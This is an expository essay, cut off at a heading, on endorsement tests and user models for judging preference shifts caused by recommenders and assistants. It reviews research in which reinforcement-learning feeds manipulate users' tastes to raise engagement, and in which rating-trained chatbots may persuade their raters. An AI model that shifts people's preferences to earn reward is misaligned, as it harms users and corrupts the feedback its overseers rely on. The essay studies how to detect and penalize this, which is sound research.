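# Predicting what a user would endorse: how the dependence on a model of the user returns

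## Endorsement tests and the cost of asking users

An endorsement test judges a *preference shift*, a change in what a person wants, likes or values, by whether that person approves of it. Such tests matter for AI systems that can alter what their users want. Recommender systems, which select the videos, posts or products each user sees, are a much-studied example. Some of the shifts that an AI system may have caused look like manipulation and others look like education, so a designer needs a way to tell them apart.

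One way to judge a change in a person's tastes is to forecast how those tastes would have developed without the system and treat large departures from the forecast as suspect. An endorsement test instead asks the person whether the change is welcome, which removes the need for this forecast if the person answers. But asking has drawbacks, and large platforms already predict many of the answers they do not collect.

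### A feed that gains by changing taste

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, built a small simulated world in which a feed does better by changing its users' tastes. Each item of content and each user's taste is represented as a direction on a circle. A user with taste u gets value u · x from an item x, and this value is highest when the two directions match. At each step the feed offers a mix of content, the user picks an item, and the user's taste then shifts slightly. The simulated users expect future content to resemble what they see now, so their tastes tend to shift toward ones that such content would satisfy.

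The users start with tastes near 130 degrees. Carroll and colleagues made users with tastes near 270 degrees choose much more consistently than others, which makes them easy to serve. They then trained feeds by reinforcement learning, which adjusts a system by trial and error to earn more reward. The reward was engagement, meaning the value users got from the items they picked. One feed was rewarded for engagement at the next step only, and another for engagement over the whole interaction. The whole-interaction feed drove users away from their original tastes and gathered them in one region of the circle. The next-step feed moved them the same way, but less. Total engagement was 7.49 for the whole-interaction feed and 5.71 for the next-step feed.

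Nobody had programmed the long-sighted feed to change users, but its reward at each step depended on the user's tastes at that step. It could therefore increase its reward either by finding better items for the user or by making the user easier to please, and the reward did not distinguish between the two. Replacing engagement with reported satisfaction would not help by itself, because a satisfied answer counts the same whether or not the feed has changed the user.

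Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that they chose a setting in which the incentive would show, and that real settings may not have it. The evidence that feeds change people is stronger than the evidence that feeds benefit from doing so. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned American users of X to an algorithmic or a chronological feed for about seven weeks in 2023, and 4,965 of them completed the study. Among people who had been using the chronological feed, switching to the algorithm increased engagement by 0.14 standard deviations and moved positions on policy and current events 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction. Neither partisanship nor hostility between parties changed measurably. Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect, and an earlier study that switched it off on Facebook and Instagram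 had found no political effects. Gauthier and colleagues explain their result partly by the fact that people keep following the activist accounts to which the algorithm led them.

The experiment shows why turning off a feed does not let a designer find out what people would have been like without it. It does not show that X's algorithm increased engagement by changing opinions, which is the mechanism in the simulation.

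### Forecasting the drift

Carroll and colleagues' remedy relies on a *drift forecast*, a prediction of how a person's preferences would change with or without a given system. The forecast comes from a *user model*, a set of explicit or learned assumptions about how a person chooses, makes mistakes, changes and judges.

A platform's logs record what the feed offered and what the user picked, but not what the user prefers. To infer preferences from picks, Carroll and colleagues assume that the probability of picking item x is proportional to the share of x in the offered mix, multiplied by exp(β u · x), where u represents the user's preferences and β measures how consistently the user follows them. When β is 0, preferences have no effect on the choice, and when β is high, the user nearly always picks the best match. A neural network takes a user's history and outputs a probability distribution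 over that user's next preferences. Training adjusts the network until this distribution, put through the choice formula, predicts users' actual picks. To forecast the effect of a new feed, the designer has the feed offer content to a simulated user, draws a pick, adds it to the history and repeats, then averages the results over many such runs.

A forecast of preference shifts doesn't identify which ones are bad. Carroll and colleagues name some "safe" shifts and penalize departures from them. In the crudest, the user keeps the preferences they started with. In the other, preferences change as they would under a feed that shows content at random, which stands in for having no recommender. The ideal behind it is a user who could see and digest all the content there is, but no such user exists to supply data. The training objective then adds up the chosen items' engagement under three sets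 of tastes: the user's current tastes, their starting tastes, and the tastes they would have had with the random feed. A feed that gets engagement only by changing the user's tastes scores badly on the last two.

The results below come from Carroll and colleagues' simulation, with the true rules of preference change available for both training and scoring.

| Feed | Value under current tastes | Under starting tastes | Under random-feed tastes | Sum |
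|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Long-sighted | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Long-sighted, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

The unpenalized long-sighted feed delivered nothing of value by the standards users had when they first opened the app. The penalized feed scores higher on the sum, as expected, because it was trained on that sum. It got about 30 percent less engagement than the unpenalized feed, though Carroll and colleagues describe the loss as slight.

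In practice a designer would have only the learned user model, so Carroll and colleagues repeated the exercise using that model for both training and scoring. The feeds kept the same ranking, but their scores were less reliable. The learned model scored the penalized feed at 15.15, close to its true total of 15.52, but it scored the unpenalized feed at 7.17 when the true total was 3.36. The larger error therefore overrated the manipulative feed, which is the one a designer needs to catch. A plausible reason is that the training logs came from random or nearly random feeds, and they warn that forecasts can suffer when a new feed leads users far from anything in the logs.

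More varied logs might fix an error of that kind. *Misspecification* is worse, because it is a mismatch between the user model and the person that more data of the same kind does not remove. The choice formula is the obvious place for it in this method. Choices depend on β and u only through their product, so a person with strong tastes who chooses carelessly and a person with mild tastes who chooses carefully can leave identical logs, and more clicks will not distinguish them. The simulation avoids this ambiguity by giving every taste the same strength, which is itself an assumption about people. More generally, Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022), in *Recognising the importance of preference change*, cite a proof by Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann that behaviour alone cannot reveal both what someone prefers and how rational they are, unless the observer adds normative assumptions.

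Carroll and colleagues found that preference estimates stayed close to the best possible ones when β was moderately wrong, but got worse with larger errors. The wrong formula also predicted users' picks less well, so designers can compare candidate formulas by how well they predict picks. Carroll and colleagues note that different distributions of preferences can imply the same picks, in which case designers cannot use picks to tell them apart. The random-feed baseline is even harder to verify, because designers cannot observe how a user who spent two years with one feed would have developed with another.

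### Shifts that people welcome

Ashton and Franklin (2022), in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, argue that even a perfect drift forecast would be the wrong standard, since some people like the way a recommender has changed them. A listener who comes to love string quartets because a feed kept offering them has departed from both safe baselines, and may be delighted about it. Carroll and colleagues concede that no list of safe shifts is complete, so their method will penalize some harmless feeds. Ashton and Franklin go further, and hold that no analysis of causes can separate welcome shifts from unwelcome ones and that the designer has to learn what users think of their own preferences.

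Ashton and Franklin distinguish several views a user might hold about their own preferences and how those change. A *meta-preference* is a preference about one's own preferences. Someone can enjoy a film but wish they did not (a guilty pleasure), or dislike exercise and dislike that about themselves. People also have preferences about what they will prefer in future. One of the two authors dislikes mushrooms but would like to like them, so as not to miss out on mushroom dishes. This differs from merely disapproving of a present taste, since a person may have no wish to lose a guilty pleasure. Lastly, people care about how their preferences change. Ashton and Franklin contrast self-development, which people usually welcome, with manipulation by an outside party, which happens without the target's permission.

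The distinctions affect which questions an endorsement test has to include. "Are you glad that you now enjoy political commentary?" is about the outcome. Someone who would be angry to learn how a platform got them to enjoy it could still sincerely answer yes.

As a practical measure, they propose getting users' consent in advance. If a recommender could predict how a recommendation would change a user, it could first ask whether the user would accept that change. They compare this with film classification, which warns viewers about a film's contents before they watch.

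Asking users whether they endorse a shift does not remove the need to predict it, because a request for consent has to describe the shift, and that description is a drift forecast. If the forecast is wrong, the user approves one change and undergoes another. Film classification avoids this problem only because it makes no claim about effects. It lists the violence and swearing and leaves viewers to work out how these will affect them. That is tolerable for a single film, but much less so for a feed that works through thousands of small exposures.

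If the system asks afterwards, the user can judge the shift without a forecast, but the system has already changed the user who answers. Ashton and Franklin warn that a recommender could target meta-preferences first and then change the user's other preferences with the user's approval. They think meta-preferences are more stable than ordinary likes and dislikes, but leave open how easily a recommender could change them.

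### Why designers stop asking

A designer who wants real verdicts from users will run short of them, because training requires judgments much faster than people can give them. Carroll and colleagues trained each feed in under half an hour on a laptop, in batches of 1,200, with a penalty computed for every simulated step. Replacing each penalty with a human verdict would have meant stopping at every batch to collect 1,200 answers. It would also have exposed real people to half-trained feeds, some of them manipulative, a risk the researchers give as one reason for training in simulation.

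People also tire of questions. Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation*, report figures from Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video company. Its questionnaire is one line under the video that asks whether the viewer is satisfied, and viewers answer with one tap. Because even this interrupts people, the company shows it on about 0.5 percent of video views, and viewers click on fewer than 2 percent of the questionnaires they see, which gives less than one answer for every 10,000 views. Asking viewers whether they approve of how half a year of videos has changed their tastes would take much more thought from them, and there is little reason to expect a higher response rate.

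Asking users what they endorse can also change their answers. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, review decades of research in which people appear to form their preferences on the spot. People view a medical treatment more favorably when they hear its survival rate than when they hear its mortality rate, although the two numbers carry the same information. Their stated preferences also depend on whether a researcher asks them to choose between options, rate them or put a price on them. Kanwal and Tran conclude that "elicitation is itself an intervention in preference formation". An endorsement test meant to judge preference shifts can therefore cause small shifts itself, and a system that asks often enough may teach its users what to approve of.

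The last obstacle is one that no budget removes. Sometimes the verdict that matters belongs to a person who does not exist. Kanwal and Tran would judge a course of interaction from the preferences the user holds at the end of it, and when the system has to choose its next action that later user is not there to ask. If the designer is comparing five possible feeds, there are five later users, and at most one of them will ever come about. Many theories of a person's interests call for someone more elusive still. As Franklin and colleagues note, they appeal to what the person would prefer with full information, rational reflection, no pressure and enough time. (Which of these people should have the last word is a separate problem, with its own formal literature.)

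The usual response is to predict users' answers. In its account of its recommendation system, YouTube says it asks some viewers to rate videos from one to five stars. Since most people do not fill out a survey on every video, it trains a model to predict the responses "for everyone", and it keeps some real answers out of the training to check the predictions. Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes a similar system. Facebook asks a random sample of viewers how well a video matches their interests, and a model extends their answers to other views. The model gets 71.5 percent of cases right. Its precision is 63.2 percent, so more than a third of the videos it classes as a match are not, according to the viewers' answers. Facebook uses the model's score to rank some videos higher and others lower.

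That is still better than the rule of thumb it replaced, which had a precision of 48.3 percent. Meta reports that in a trial with more than ten million users, high survey ratings rose by 5.4 percent and low ones fell by 6.84 percent. The surveys cover single videos and not shifts in taste, so at best they resemble a simpler endorsement test. But the system acts on a prediction in place of the user's answer, and a designer who wanted to test for endorsement at the same scale would have to do the same, perhaps using a language model to make the predictions.

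### The argument to be tested

The reasoning so far yields an argument with three premises and a conclusion:

1. An endorsement test avoids the need for a user model only if the user answers it.
2. When the user does not answer, an *endorsement predictor* answers in the user's place. The term covers any model that supplies a person's answer to an endorsement test without asking them.
3. An endorsement predictor is a user model.
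4. Therefore the predictor's errors enter the objective that the system optimizes, as the errors of a drift forecast did.

The first premise favors the test, because asking for consent in advance requires a drift forecast even when the user replies. The second describes a practice that designers could change. They could keep a system from influencing users wherever they have no answer, or ask a small random sample of users and use the replies to correct the predictions for the rest. The third holds for any kind of predictor. A model that fills in missing survey answers contains assumptions about how people judge, just as Carroll and colleagues' network contained assumptions about how people choose, and either set can be wrong in ways that more data will not reveal.

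The conclusion doesn't establish how large the errors are. Predicting endorsement may be easier than forecasting drift, because the predictor only has to get one answer right, approval or disapproval, while a drift forecast has to follow a person's preferences over a whole course of interaction. But a prediction of what people would endorse is tested only when somebody asks them, whereas a forecast of what they will click next is tested every time they click.

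## Specifying whose verdict the predictor should give

Before training or testing an endorsement predictor, a designer has to decide which answer counts as correct. Looking up the user's opinion isn't enough, because people change their minds. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) imagine Alice, who has health problems. She asks her AI assistant to help her eat better and to refuse any requests she makes for unhealthy food in future. Later, she tells it to ignore those instructions and order fast food.

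Suppose a designer is building a predictor of whether Alice would endorse an assistant that places the order. The designer must estimate how the order will affect her, since it may lead to one bad dinner or to her giving up on healthy eating altogether. The designer must also choose whether to predict the verdict of Alice as she was when she made the rule, as she is now, or as she will be in a year. Somebody has to decide whether her request is a change of mind or a lapse.

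The predicted verdict on an action a is the average of R_θ(ξ) over the courses of events ξ that could follow a. Here θ is a *preference state*, meaning everything about a person at a given time that affects how they evaluate outcomes, and R_θ(ξ) is the value the person would put on ξ in that state. Computing the average requires a forecast of how likely each ξ is and a choice of which preference state to use. Estimating R_θ from what people say and do also requires an error model, which is an account of which of their reactions are mistakes.

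### What the action does to the person

Carroll and colleagues supply a notation that makes the forecast and the judging state explicit. They start from the Markov decision process, the standard model of an agent that acts step by step. It has a set of situations, a set of actions, a rule for how likely each next situation is, and one fixed reward function that scores every step. In their extension, the dynamic reward Markov decision process, the person who does the scoring can change along the way. Its ingredients are:

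- S, the possible situations in the outside world
- Θ, the preference states the person can be in
- A, the actions open to the AI system
- T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a), the probability that after action a the world moves from s to s′ and the person from θ to θ′
- R_θ(s, a, s′), the value that the person, when in state θ, puts on that step

A person in one state can also score steps that happen while they are in another. For example, someone who is sober may have firm views about what their friends should do when that person is drunk.

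The rule T includes a forecast of how a person's preferences will drift. To learn T, Carroll and colleagues suggest collecting data on many people, grouping those who share a preference state, and estimating one reward function per group. They would then fit T to records of how people moved between states. This works only if different people can share a preference state, everyone changes by the same rules, and researchers can observe which state each person is in. The closest attempt they know of is the 2022 feed simulation, where the states were hidden.

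A predictor that gives the verdict the user would reach at the end of the interaction still has to estimate how the user will have changed by then. Kanwal and Tran likewise treat preferences and beliefs as hidden quantities that a system must infer from behaviour, feedback and language.

For the rest of their analysis, Carroll and colleagues assume that the designer already knows Θ, T and every R_θ, to show that even perfect knowledge of all three would not settle which state's judgment to use.

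### Bob before and after

In their main example, an AI system can at each step either expose a man called Bob to conspiracy theories, which puts him in an influenced state, or do nothing, which leaves him in his natural state or returns him to it. Bob's scores for the two options depend on his state.

| | System shows conspiracy theories | System does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Bob in his natural state | −100 | +10 |
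| Bob in his influenced state | +100 | −100 |

No policy is best by both sets of scores, which Carroll and colleagues call normative ambiguity. If Bob starts in his natural state and the system acts three times, the totals for each judging state are as follows.

| Judging state | Always show | Never show |
|---|---|---|
| The state Bob starts in | −300 | +30 |
| The state Bob ends in | +300 | +30 |
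| The state Bob would have been in without the system | −300 | +30 |
| The influenced state, if the designer privileges it | +300 | −300 |
| Whatever state Bob is in at each step | +100 | +30 |

Judging from Bob's final state leaves the system free to influence him. A single exposure is enough to score higher than leaving him alone, because the influenced Bob values it at 100 and the natural Bob values being left alone at only 10. A yes-or-no endorsement test at the end doesn't prevent this either. The influenced Bob approves of what the system showed him and the natural Bob approves of having been spared it, so the system would pass whether or not it influenced him. Carroll and colleagues see a resemblance to the usual way of training chatbots on human ratings, since raters judge an answer after reading it, when it has already had a chance to persuade them.

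Judging from Bob's initial state protects him here, but only because he starts out in his natural state. If he had started out influenced, the best policy by this standard would keep him that way and bring him back if he ever left that state. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in. Asking Bob again every few months might not undo it, because the influenced Bob would keep saying he wants to stay as he is.

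A system that serves someone's initial preferences can still have a reason to change them, as an example that Carroll and colleagues adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit shows. Derek's great ambition is to be a poet, even if poetry makes him unhappy, but he never gets round to it. A system that judges by this ambition will push him into the life of a poet. He then hates that life and scores every further step at −10, but the system keeps encouraging him because it still judges by the ambition he no longer has.

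The random-feed baseline in the 2022 simulation was based on the naturally evolved state, the one the person would have reached without the system. Using this state as the standard lets people grow, so it avoids the crudest form of lock-in. It does not help Derek, who would have stayed ambitious and idle on his own. It also gives the system no credit for improvements the person would not have made alone, which is a serious loss for a tutoring program. Finally, it again requires a forecast of the person's life without the system.

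A designer may instead declare that the user's judgments in one particular state are the ones that count. Carroll and colleagues do not object to privileging a state if this leads to good behaviour, but someone has to choose the state, and that is a moral choice. Privileging Derek's ambition would again make him an unhappy poet.

The last row of the table adds up Bob's scores at each step, which is roughly what a feed trained on long-run engagement does. Over two steps, leaving him alone scores higher, by 20 to 0. From three steps on, the gains from the influenced Bob outweigh the one bad score from the natural Bob. But adding their scores makes sense only if both use the same units, and the example doesn't establish that they do. Someone might reply that the natural Bob would have scored the exposure at −1,000 if he truly minded, but then the influenced Bob could raise his own scores in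 response, and each could keep changing his scores to outweigh the other's.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight such objectives in all and find that each either permits influence people may not want or is so cautious that doing nothing is often the only option left. (The most cautious requires every reachable preference state to agree.)

Carroll and colleagues then give a second example with the same numbers. Diana is tired and scrolling on her couch, and an AI trainer can nudge her to work out. While tired, she scores the nudge at −100. Once energized, she scores it at +100 and wants the trainer to nudge her in future even when she will not feel like it. Many people who want the system to leave Bob alone will think the trainer does Diana a favour, though Carroll and colleagues note that she may have a right to stay on her couch. If both intuitions are correct, no formula that uses only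 the scores and the transitions can be right in both cases, because those are the same for Bob and Diana.

The argument depends on how little the model contains, as Carroll and colleagues partly concede. A fuller description might include whether the system deceived the person, or what the person thinks of being changed by it. The scores in their model reflect such meta-preferences only indirectly, and Carroll and colleagues doubt that anyone could elicit everything relevant in practice. A predictor trained only on before-and-after satisfaction scores has no basis for treating Bob and Diana differently.

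### A terminal state with limits

Kanwal and Tran start from the same formalism but still use the person's final preferences to judge the whole interaction, an approach they call reflective endorsement. They measure how dissatisfied the person would be when looking back with those preferences. Dissatisfaction is high if the person would prefer some readily available revision of what happened. A policy is admissible only if this dissatisfaction stays below a fixed tolerance.

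By itself, this rule would allow the system that made Bob a conspiracy theorist. Kanwal and Tran therefore combine it with other constraints, two of which are relevant to Bob's case. *Bounded influence* limits how far the person's expected preferences under the system can differ from those under a baseline policy, both at each step and in total over the whole interaction. *Epistemic integrity* requires that the system not increase factual errors in the beliefs that the person's preferences develop from.

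The factual constraint gives a reason to treat Bob and Diana differently, because false conspiracy theories make Bob's beliefs less accurate, while a nudge to exercise need not do the same to Diana's. The limit on influence distinguishes them less clearly, because the result depends on the baseline. Diana has moved as far as Bob compared with no intervention, but she may have ended up just where a human trainer would have led her. Kanwal and Tran allow for this choice of baseline, and suggest that in education the right comparison may be a human tutor. Choosing the baseline therefore settles part of the moral question, but someone still has to forecast what the person would have become under it.

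The verdict also depends on the end point, and Kanwal and Tran acknowledge that their rule is relative to the horizon. Alice might approve of the fast food at midnight, regret it in the morning and have forgotten it by spring. Kanwal and Tran mention judging over a window of time as an alternative. Their proposal is a sketch without experiments, and it does not specify the measure of dissatisfaction, the tolerances or the baseline.

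### Appeals to a better-informed self

If none of the judgments a person makes in their actual states should be final, a designer can appeal to a *reflective verdict*, the judgment the person would give under stated better conditions, such as more information or more time to think. Some theorists set very demanding conditions. In 2004 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, proposed that a powerful AI should act on what people would want if they "knew more, thought faster" and were closer to the people they wished to be. He called this coherent extrapolated volition. He had humanity as a whole in mind, but Carroll and colleagues observe that the same reasoning applies to one person.

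In the 1980s, the philosopher Peter Railton had worked out a version for individuals. He asks what a person's fully informed self would want the actual self to want, given the actual self's circumstances. He doesn't ask what the informed self would want for itself, because a fully informed person has different needs from an ignorant one. In his example, a sick traveler craves milk, unaware that he is dehydrated and that milk will not help. His informed self would want him to want clear fluids.

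The traveler needs only one fact, but choosing a career or a way of life takes far more information, and there the idea faces two objections. David Sobel argued in 1994 that no single self could properly appreciate all the lives open to a person. The character of some lives depends partly on not knowing the alternatives, and a self that sampled the lives in a different order might rank them differently. In 1995, Connie Rosati questioned the authority of the result. Acquiring so much information could turn someone into a very different person, and the actual person may see no reason to defer to what that new person approves of.

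Both objections matter for prediction, because if informed selves disagree, there may be no single correct answer to predict. Some conditions are also impossible to test. Carroll and colleagues note that Roderick Firth's 1952 theory of this kind required the ideal observer to be omniscient, and researchers have no such observer to check a predictor's output. Milder conditions are easier to test. If a reflective verdict means the user's answer after a week's thought and a plain explanation of how the feed works, researchers can give some real users both and record their answers.

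### Which reactions count as mistakes

A designer could avoid modelling users' mistakes by predicting only what users would answer if asked today, and could then check the predictions against real answers. But the predictor would reproduce the effects of whatever misleads users, including any false beliefs that the system itself has encouraged. A predictor of the verdicts users would reach on reflection has to correct for these effects, and when it learns from behaviour, it needs an error model to identify what to correct.

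The default error model in this field is noisy rationality, the assumption in the 2022 choice formula that people mostly pick what they value most and otherwise err at random. Carroll and colleagues point out that a method using this assumption will infer that people want clickbait because they click on it, and that a weak chess player is trying to lose. Bob's scores in the tables above are supposed to come from such methods, so they already reflect his mistakes.

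In a 2015 post called "The easy goal inference problem is still hard", the AI researcher Paul Christiano argued that working out what a person wants would remain hard even if the designer had a complete record of what the person would do in every possible situation and unlimited computing power to analyze it. To do better than imitate the person, an algorithm has to separate their aims from their errors, which requires a description of the errors. A more accurate model of behaviour reproduces the errors more faithfully but doesn't show which parts of the behaviour are errors.

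Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved theorems about this difficulty. They describe a person by a pair (p, R). The reward function R represents what the person wants. The planner p is everything that turns those wants into actions, including all biases and mistakes. A pair is compatible with the person's complete behaviour π if p(R) = π.

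Their first result is that every reward function R is compatible with π, because for any R there is a planner that ignores it and produces π regardless. Whatever the observer then does on the person's behalf, some reward function compatible with the evidence makes the loss at least half as bad as the worst possible.

Armstrong and Mindermann show that preferring the simplest theory that fits the data, as scientists often do, doesn't help here. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes a pair. In one of the simplest pairs, the person wants nothing and behaves as they do for no reason. In another, the person wants to do exactly what they are doing at every moment and never errs. In a third, they want the opposite and get it wrong every time. Worse, we can reverse both parts of the pair that a sensible observer would consider correct, so that the person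 wants the opposite of R and pursues it backwards. This leaves the behaviour unchanged and makes the description hardly any longer.

Program length depends on the programming language, so these results hold for languages that are "reasonable" in a sense Armstrong and Mindermann define. They also conjecture, based on informal arguments, that the sensible pair is more complex than the absurd ones. Identifying the sensible pair therefore requires *normative assumptions*, which are beliefs about what people are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational behaviour.

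### Two readings of one habit

The practical difficulty is choosing between two sensible theories of what a user wants, since nobody would build a predictor on the theory that users want the opposite of everything they choose. Suppose a user opens a video app on nine nights out of ten. When she tidies up her phone on Sunday mornings, she deletes the app three times out of four, then reinstalls it by evening. The app has built up her habit over six months, and a predictor has to say whether she would endorse the habit after thinking it over.

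Let v be the value she would, on reflection, put on having the app in her evenings over not having it. A positive v means she endorses the habit. Temptation may add t to the app's appeal at night, and passing guilt may subtract g on Sunday mornings. If her choices are noisy, the chance that she picks the app is 1 / (1 + e^(−x)), where x is v + t at night and v − g on Sundays. Her record implies that v + t is about 2.2 and v − g is about −1.1, and two user models fit it perfectly.

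| | Temptation model | Guilt model |
|---|---|---|
| Value on reflection, v | −1.1 | +2.2 |
| Temptation at night, t | 3.3 | 0 |
| Guilt on Sundays, g | 0 | 3.3 |
| Predicted chance of opening at night | 90% | 90% |
| Predicted chance of deleting on a Sunday | 75% | 75% |
| Predicted verdict on the habit | Rejects it | Endorses it |

There are three unknowns and only two measured quantities, so ten more years of logs would make the estimates of 2.2 and −1.1 more precise but still not determine v. If temptation can only increase the app's appeal and guilt can only reduce it, v must lie between −1.1 and 2.2, a range that includes both verdicts.

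A designer who ignores temptation and guilt and treats all deviations as noise gets a single answer. The best-fitting v is about 1.5, which counts as endorsement, but only because the logs contain seven nights for every Sunday. This model fits badly, since it predicts that she will pick the app 82 percent of the time both at night and on Sundays, so a careful designer would reject it. The designer would then have to choose between the temptation model and the guilt model without help from the logs.

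Simulations suggest that this kind of error can be serious. *Human irrationality* (2021) reports tests in which a robot infers what a simulated person wants, either knowing how that person is irrational or always assuming noisy rationality. Wrongly assuming noisy rationality did far more damage than the irrationality itself. In one example, a short-sighted person in a grid heads for a nearby reward because a distant one is out of view. A robot that assumes noisy rationality concludes that the near reward is almost as good as the distant one. A predictor could make the same mistake about a user who thinks only about the next hour of her evening.

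### From small modelling errors to wrong rewards

No error model will be perfect, so it matters whether a nearly correct one gives nearly correct verdicts. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, study this for the common method of choosing the reward function that makes the observed behaviour most likely. They measure how far the assumed model is from the real person using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they become more different.

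Hong and colleagues first prove a discouraging result for actions that vary continuously, as in steering a car. For any assumed model and any set of observed actions, there is a possible person who differs arbitrarily little from the model in every situation and whose most likely actions are the observed ones, but whose true reward parameters are far from the inferred ones. The squared error exceeds half its largest possible value. Hong and colleagues construct this person by distorting behaviour at exactly the actions in the data set, and they think real people are unlikely to be like this.

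Their second result requires behaviour to respond smoothly to reward. Roughly, if raising the reward of chocolate makes someone less likely to pick vanilla, raising it further must not make vanilla popular again. Under a precise version of this condition, with a constant c for its strength,

expected squared error in the reward parameters ≤ (2 / c) × D

where D is the average divergence between the person and the model in the situations the person encounters. Improving the human model therefore lowers the ceiling on the error. In experiments with grid worlds and a moon-landing video game, using both simulated biases and real players, small gaps in the human model did not lead to large errors in the reward.

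The bound is useful to a designer whose error model is roughly right, but less so to one who cannot tell whether it is. Hong and colleagues compute D using the true reward for both the person and the model. Suppose the temptation model is true of the app user and the designer adopts the guilt model. At her true value of −1.1, the guilt model predicts that she opens the app on a quarter of nights, but she opens it on nine in ten. D is therefore large, and the bound permits the large error that occurs. But the designer does not know her true value and can only fit the guilt model to her record, which it matches perfectly. Hong and colleagues also assume that the true human model and the data together determine a unique reward, because they regard identifiability as a separate question.

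### What talk of regret adds

People routinely work out what others want, though the theorems show that this cannot be done from behaviour alone. A friend who heard about the Sunday deletions would have an opinion about what the user really wants, and other friends would often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann take this agreement as evidence that people share normative assumptions, and suggest using those assumptions to narrow down the possible pairs.

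Much of this shared knowledge is in written language. People complain that they have wasted another evening, or admit that they deleted an app only because a sister teased them. A language model trained on such text has evidence that click logs lack. It can estimate which explanation is more common for a given pattern of behavior, and it can take into account anything the user has said about her evenings. It can also set aside the possibility that she wants the opposite of everything she does, since almost nobody talks about people that way.

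This reply is strong and probably rules out most of the absurd pairs, but choosing between the sensible ones is harder. If the user says on Sunday that she hates the app, her remark is one more piece of behaviour, and it may express the same guilt that made her delete the app. The remark adds a third measurement to the example, but also a new unknown, which is how much her mood affects what she says. The remark determines v only if the designer assumes that this effect is small. That assumption is often fair, for instance if she says the same thing on a relaxed Wednesday afternoon, but it is still an assumption about her.

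Armstrong and Mindermann give reasons to be cautious about self-assessment. They cite research in which the order of the questions changed the values people reported, and in which some participants changed their view of what was rational after hearing an argument. People also tend to overlook their own biases, and Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. A language model that learns from what people say about themselves and others learns these inconsistencies. Its sample may also be slanted, since someone content with an hour of videos before bed has little reason to write about it.

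Common knowledge about regret also describes people in general. Suppose two users have identical logs and neither has said anything about their evenings, but one is giving in to temptation at night and the other is giving in to guilt on Sundays. A predictor that has only their logs must give both the same verdict, and it will be wrong about one of them.

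## Using a language model to answer for the user

A predictor needs other evidence, such as survey answers, interviews or old comments, to distinguish two users with identical logs. A language model can use all of these, and designers have several ways to make it answer for a user. The methods differ in how much information about the user they give the model, and each relies on assumptions about the rest.

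### Demographic prompts and digital twins

Suppose a designer wants to know whether the woman who deletes her video app on Sundays would endorse her habit. The easiest method is to describe her briefly to a language model, perhaps by age, sex, education, region, income and politics, and ask it to answer as she would. This assumes that people who share those attributes would judge the habit alike, so the model would give the same answer for two nurses in Ohio with the same age, income and politics.

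The method also assumes that the model responds only to the attributes in the prompt. Zhang and Ma (2026), in *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, explain why this is doubtful. In written text, being 65 is associated with retirement, poorer health and a certain income. A prompt that mentions only age may therefore move the model's answers toward those of retired or sick people.

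A *digital twin* is a language model given detailed data on one person and asked to answer as that person would. Designers usually leave the model unchanged and put the person's data in the prompt, followed by the new question. *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) used data from interviews. According to *Synthetic Personalities* (Kinzinger and Hartmann, 2026), an AI interviewer questioned each of 1,052 Americans for two hours, producing about 6,500 words per person. Other researchers use surveys. For Twin-2K-500, a public data set used in many later studies, 2,058 Americans answered 500 questions on matters such as personality, reasoning and attitudes to money.

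A twin might be built from an interview in which the app user said how rested she feels after an evening of videos, or how much she resents losing the time. The method assumes that a person's answers on other subjects bear on the new question, and that the model can work out how. *From Survey Histories to Interpretable Digital Twins* (2026) points out that broad data coverage does not by itself produce a faithful twin. It proposes recording which of a person's answers enter each prediction, and in which direction they push it, so that someone can check how the answers were used.

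How the data is arranged may matter too. *Structuring Survey Histories for LLM Digital Twins* (2026) notes that summarizing Park and colleagues' interview transcripts barely reduced accuracy, while a summary of the Twin-2K-500 answers did worse than the full record. Relevance can also make up for volume. Zhang and Ma's twins predicted people's answers to personality questions nearly as well from a subset of closely related survey answers as from everything those people had said. For an endorsement predictor, a few questions about how someone feels about her evenings may be worth more than hundreds about her finances, but Twin-2K-500 has no section on meta-preferences.

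### Training on what people wrote

A twin's prompt supplies information about the person, but its knowledge of how people respond in general comes from a model that a company trained for other purposes. In *HUMANLM*, Wu, Choi and colleagues (2026) train the model itself on recorded human responses. The 216,000 responses they collected from 26,000 people include comments on news videos, book reviews, advice to strangers on Reddit, business emails and conversations with AI assistants. For most of these people, another language model condensed up to 20 of their earlier responses into a profile.

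Wu and colleagues found that models trained to reproduce people's exact words picked up a user's tone but frequently took the opposite side of the argument. Their method has the model first describe the state of mind behind a response, covering the person's beliefs, goals, values, emotions, stance and way of communicating. For a post about a wildfire, it might output "disagrees with the policy" or "feels for the victims". A second language model compares several descriptions with what the person wrote and scores how well each fits. Reinforcement learning then makes the better-fitting descriptions more likely. The trained model reasons through these states, then writes a response to match.

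HumanLM beat the best alternatives by 16.3 percent on average, but the scores were low. On a scale where 100 means that a simulated response makes the same points as the real one, it averaged 13.2, and the same model without the training averaged 9.5. On conversations with AI assistants, the setting most relevant to designing an assistant, it scored 6.1. In a separate test, 111 people wrote their own reply to a Reddit post and compared it with replies from three simulators. HumanLM's reply was the closest for 41.4 percent of them, compared with about 33 percent expected by chance.

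The training assumes that people's comments reveal the states behind them. The scoring model can check a state only against the comment, so it rewards any state that fits, whether or not the person was in it.

### Consulting simulated people

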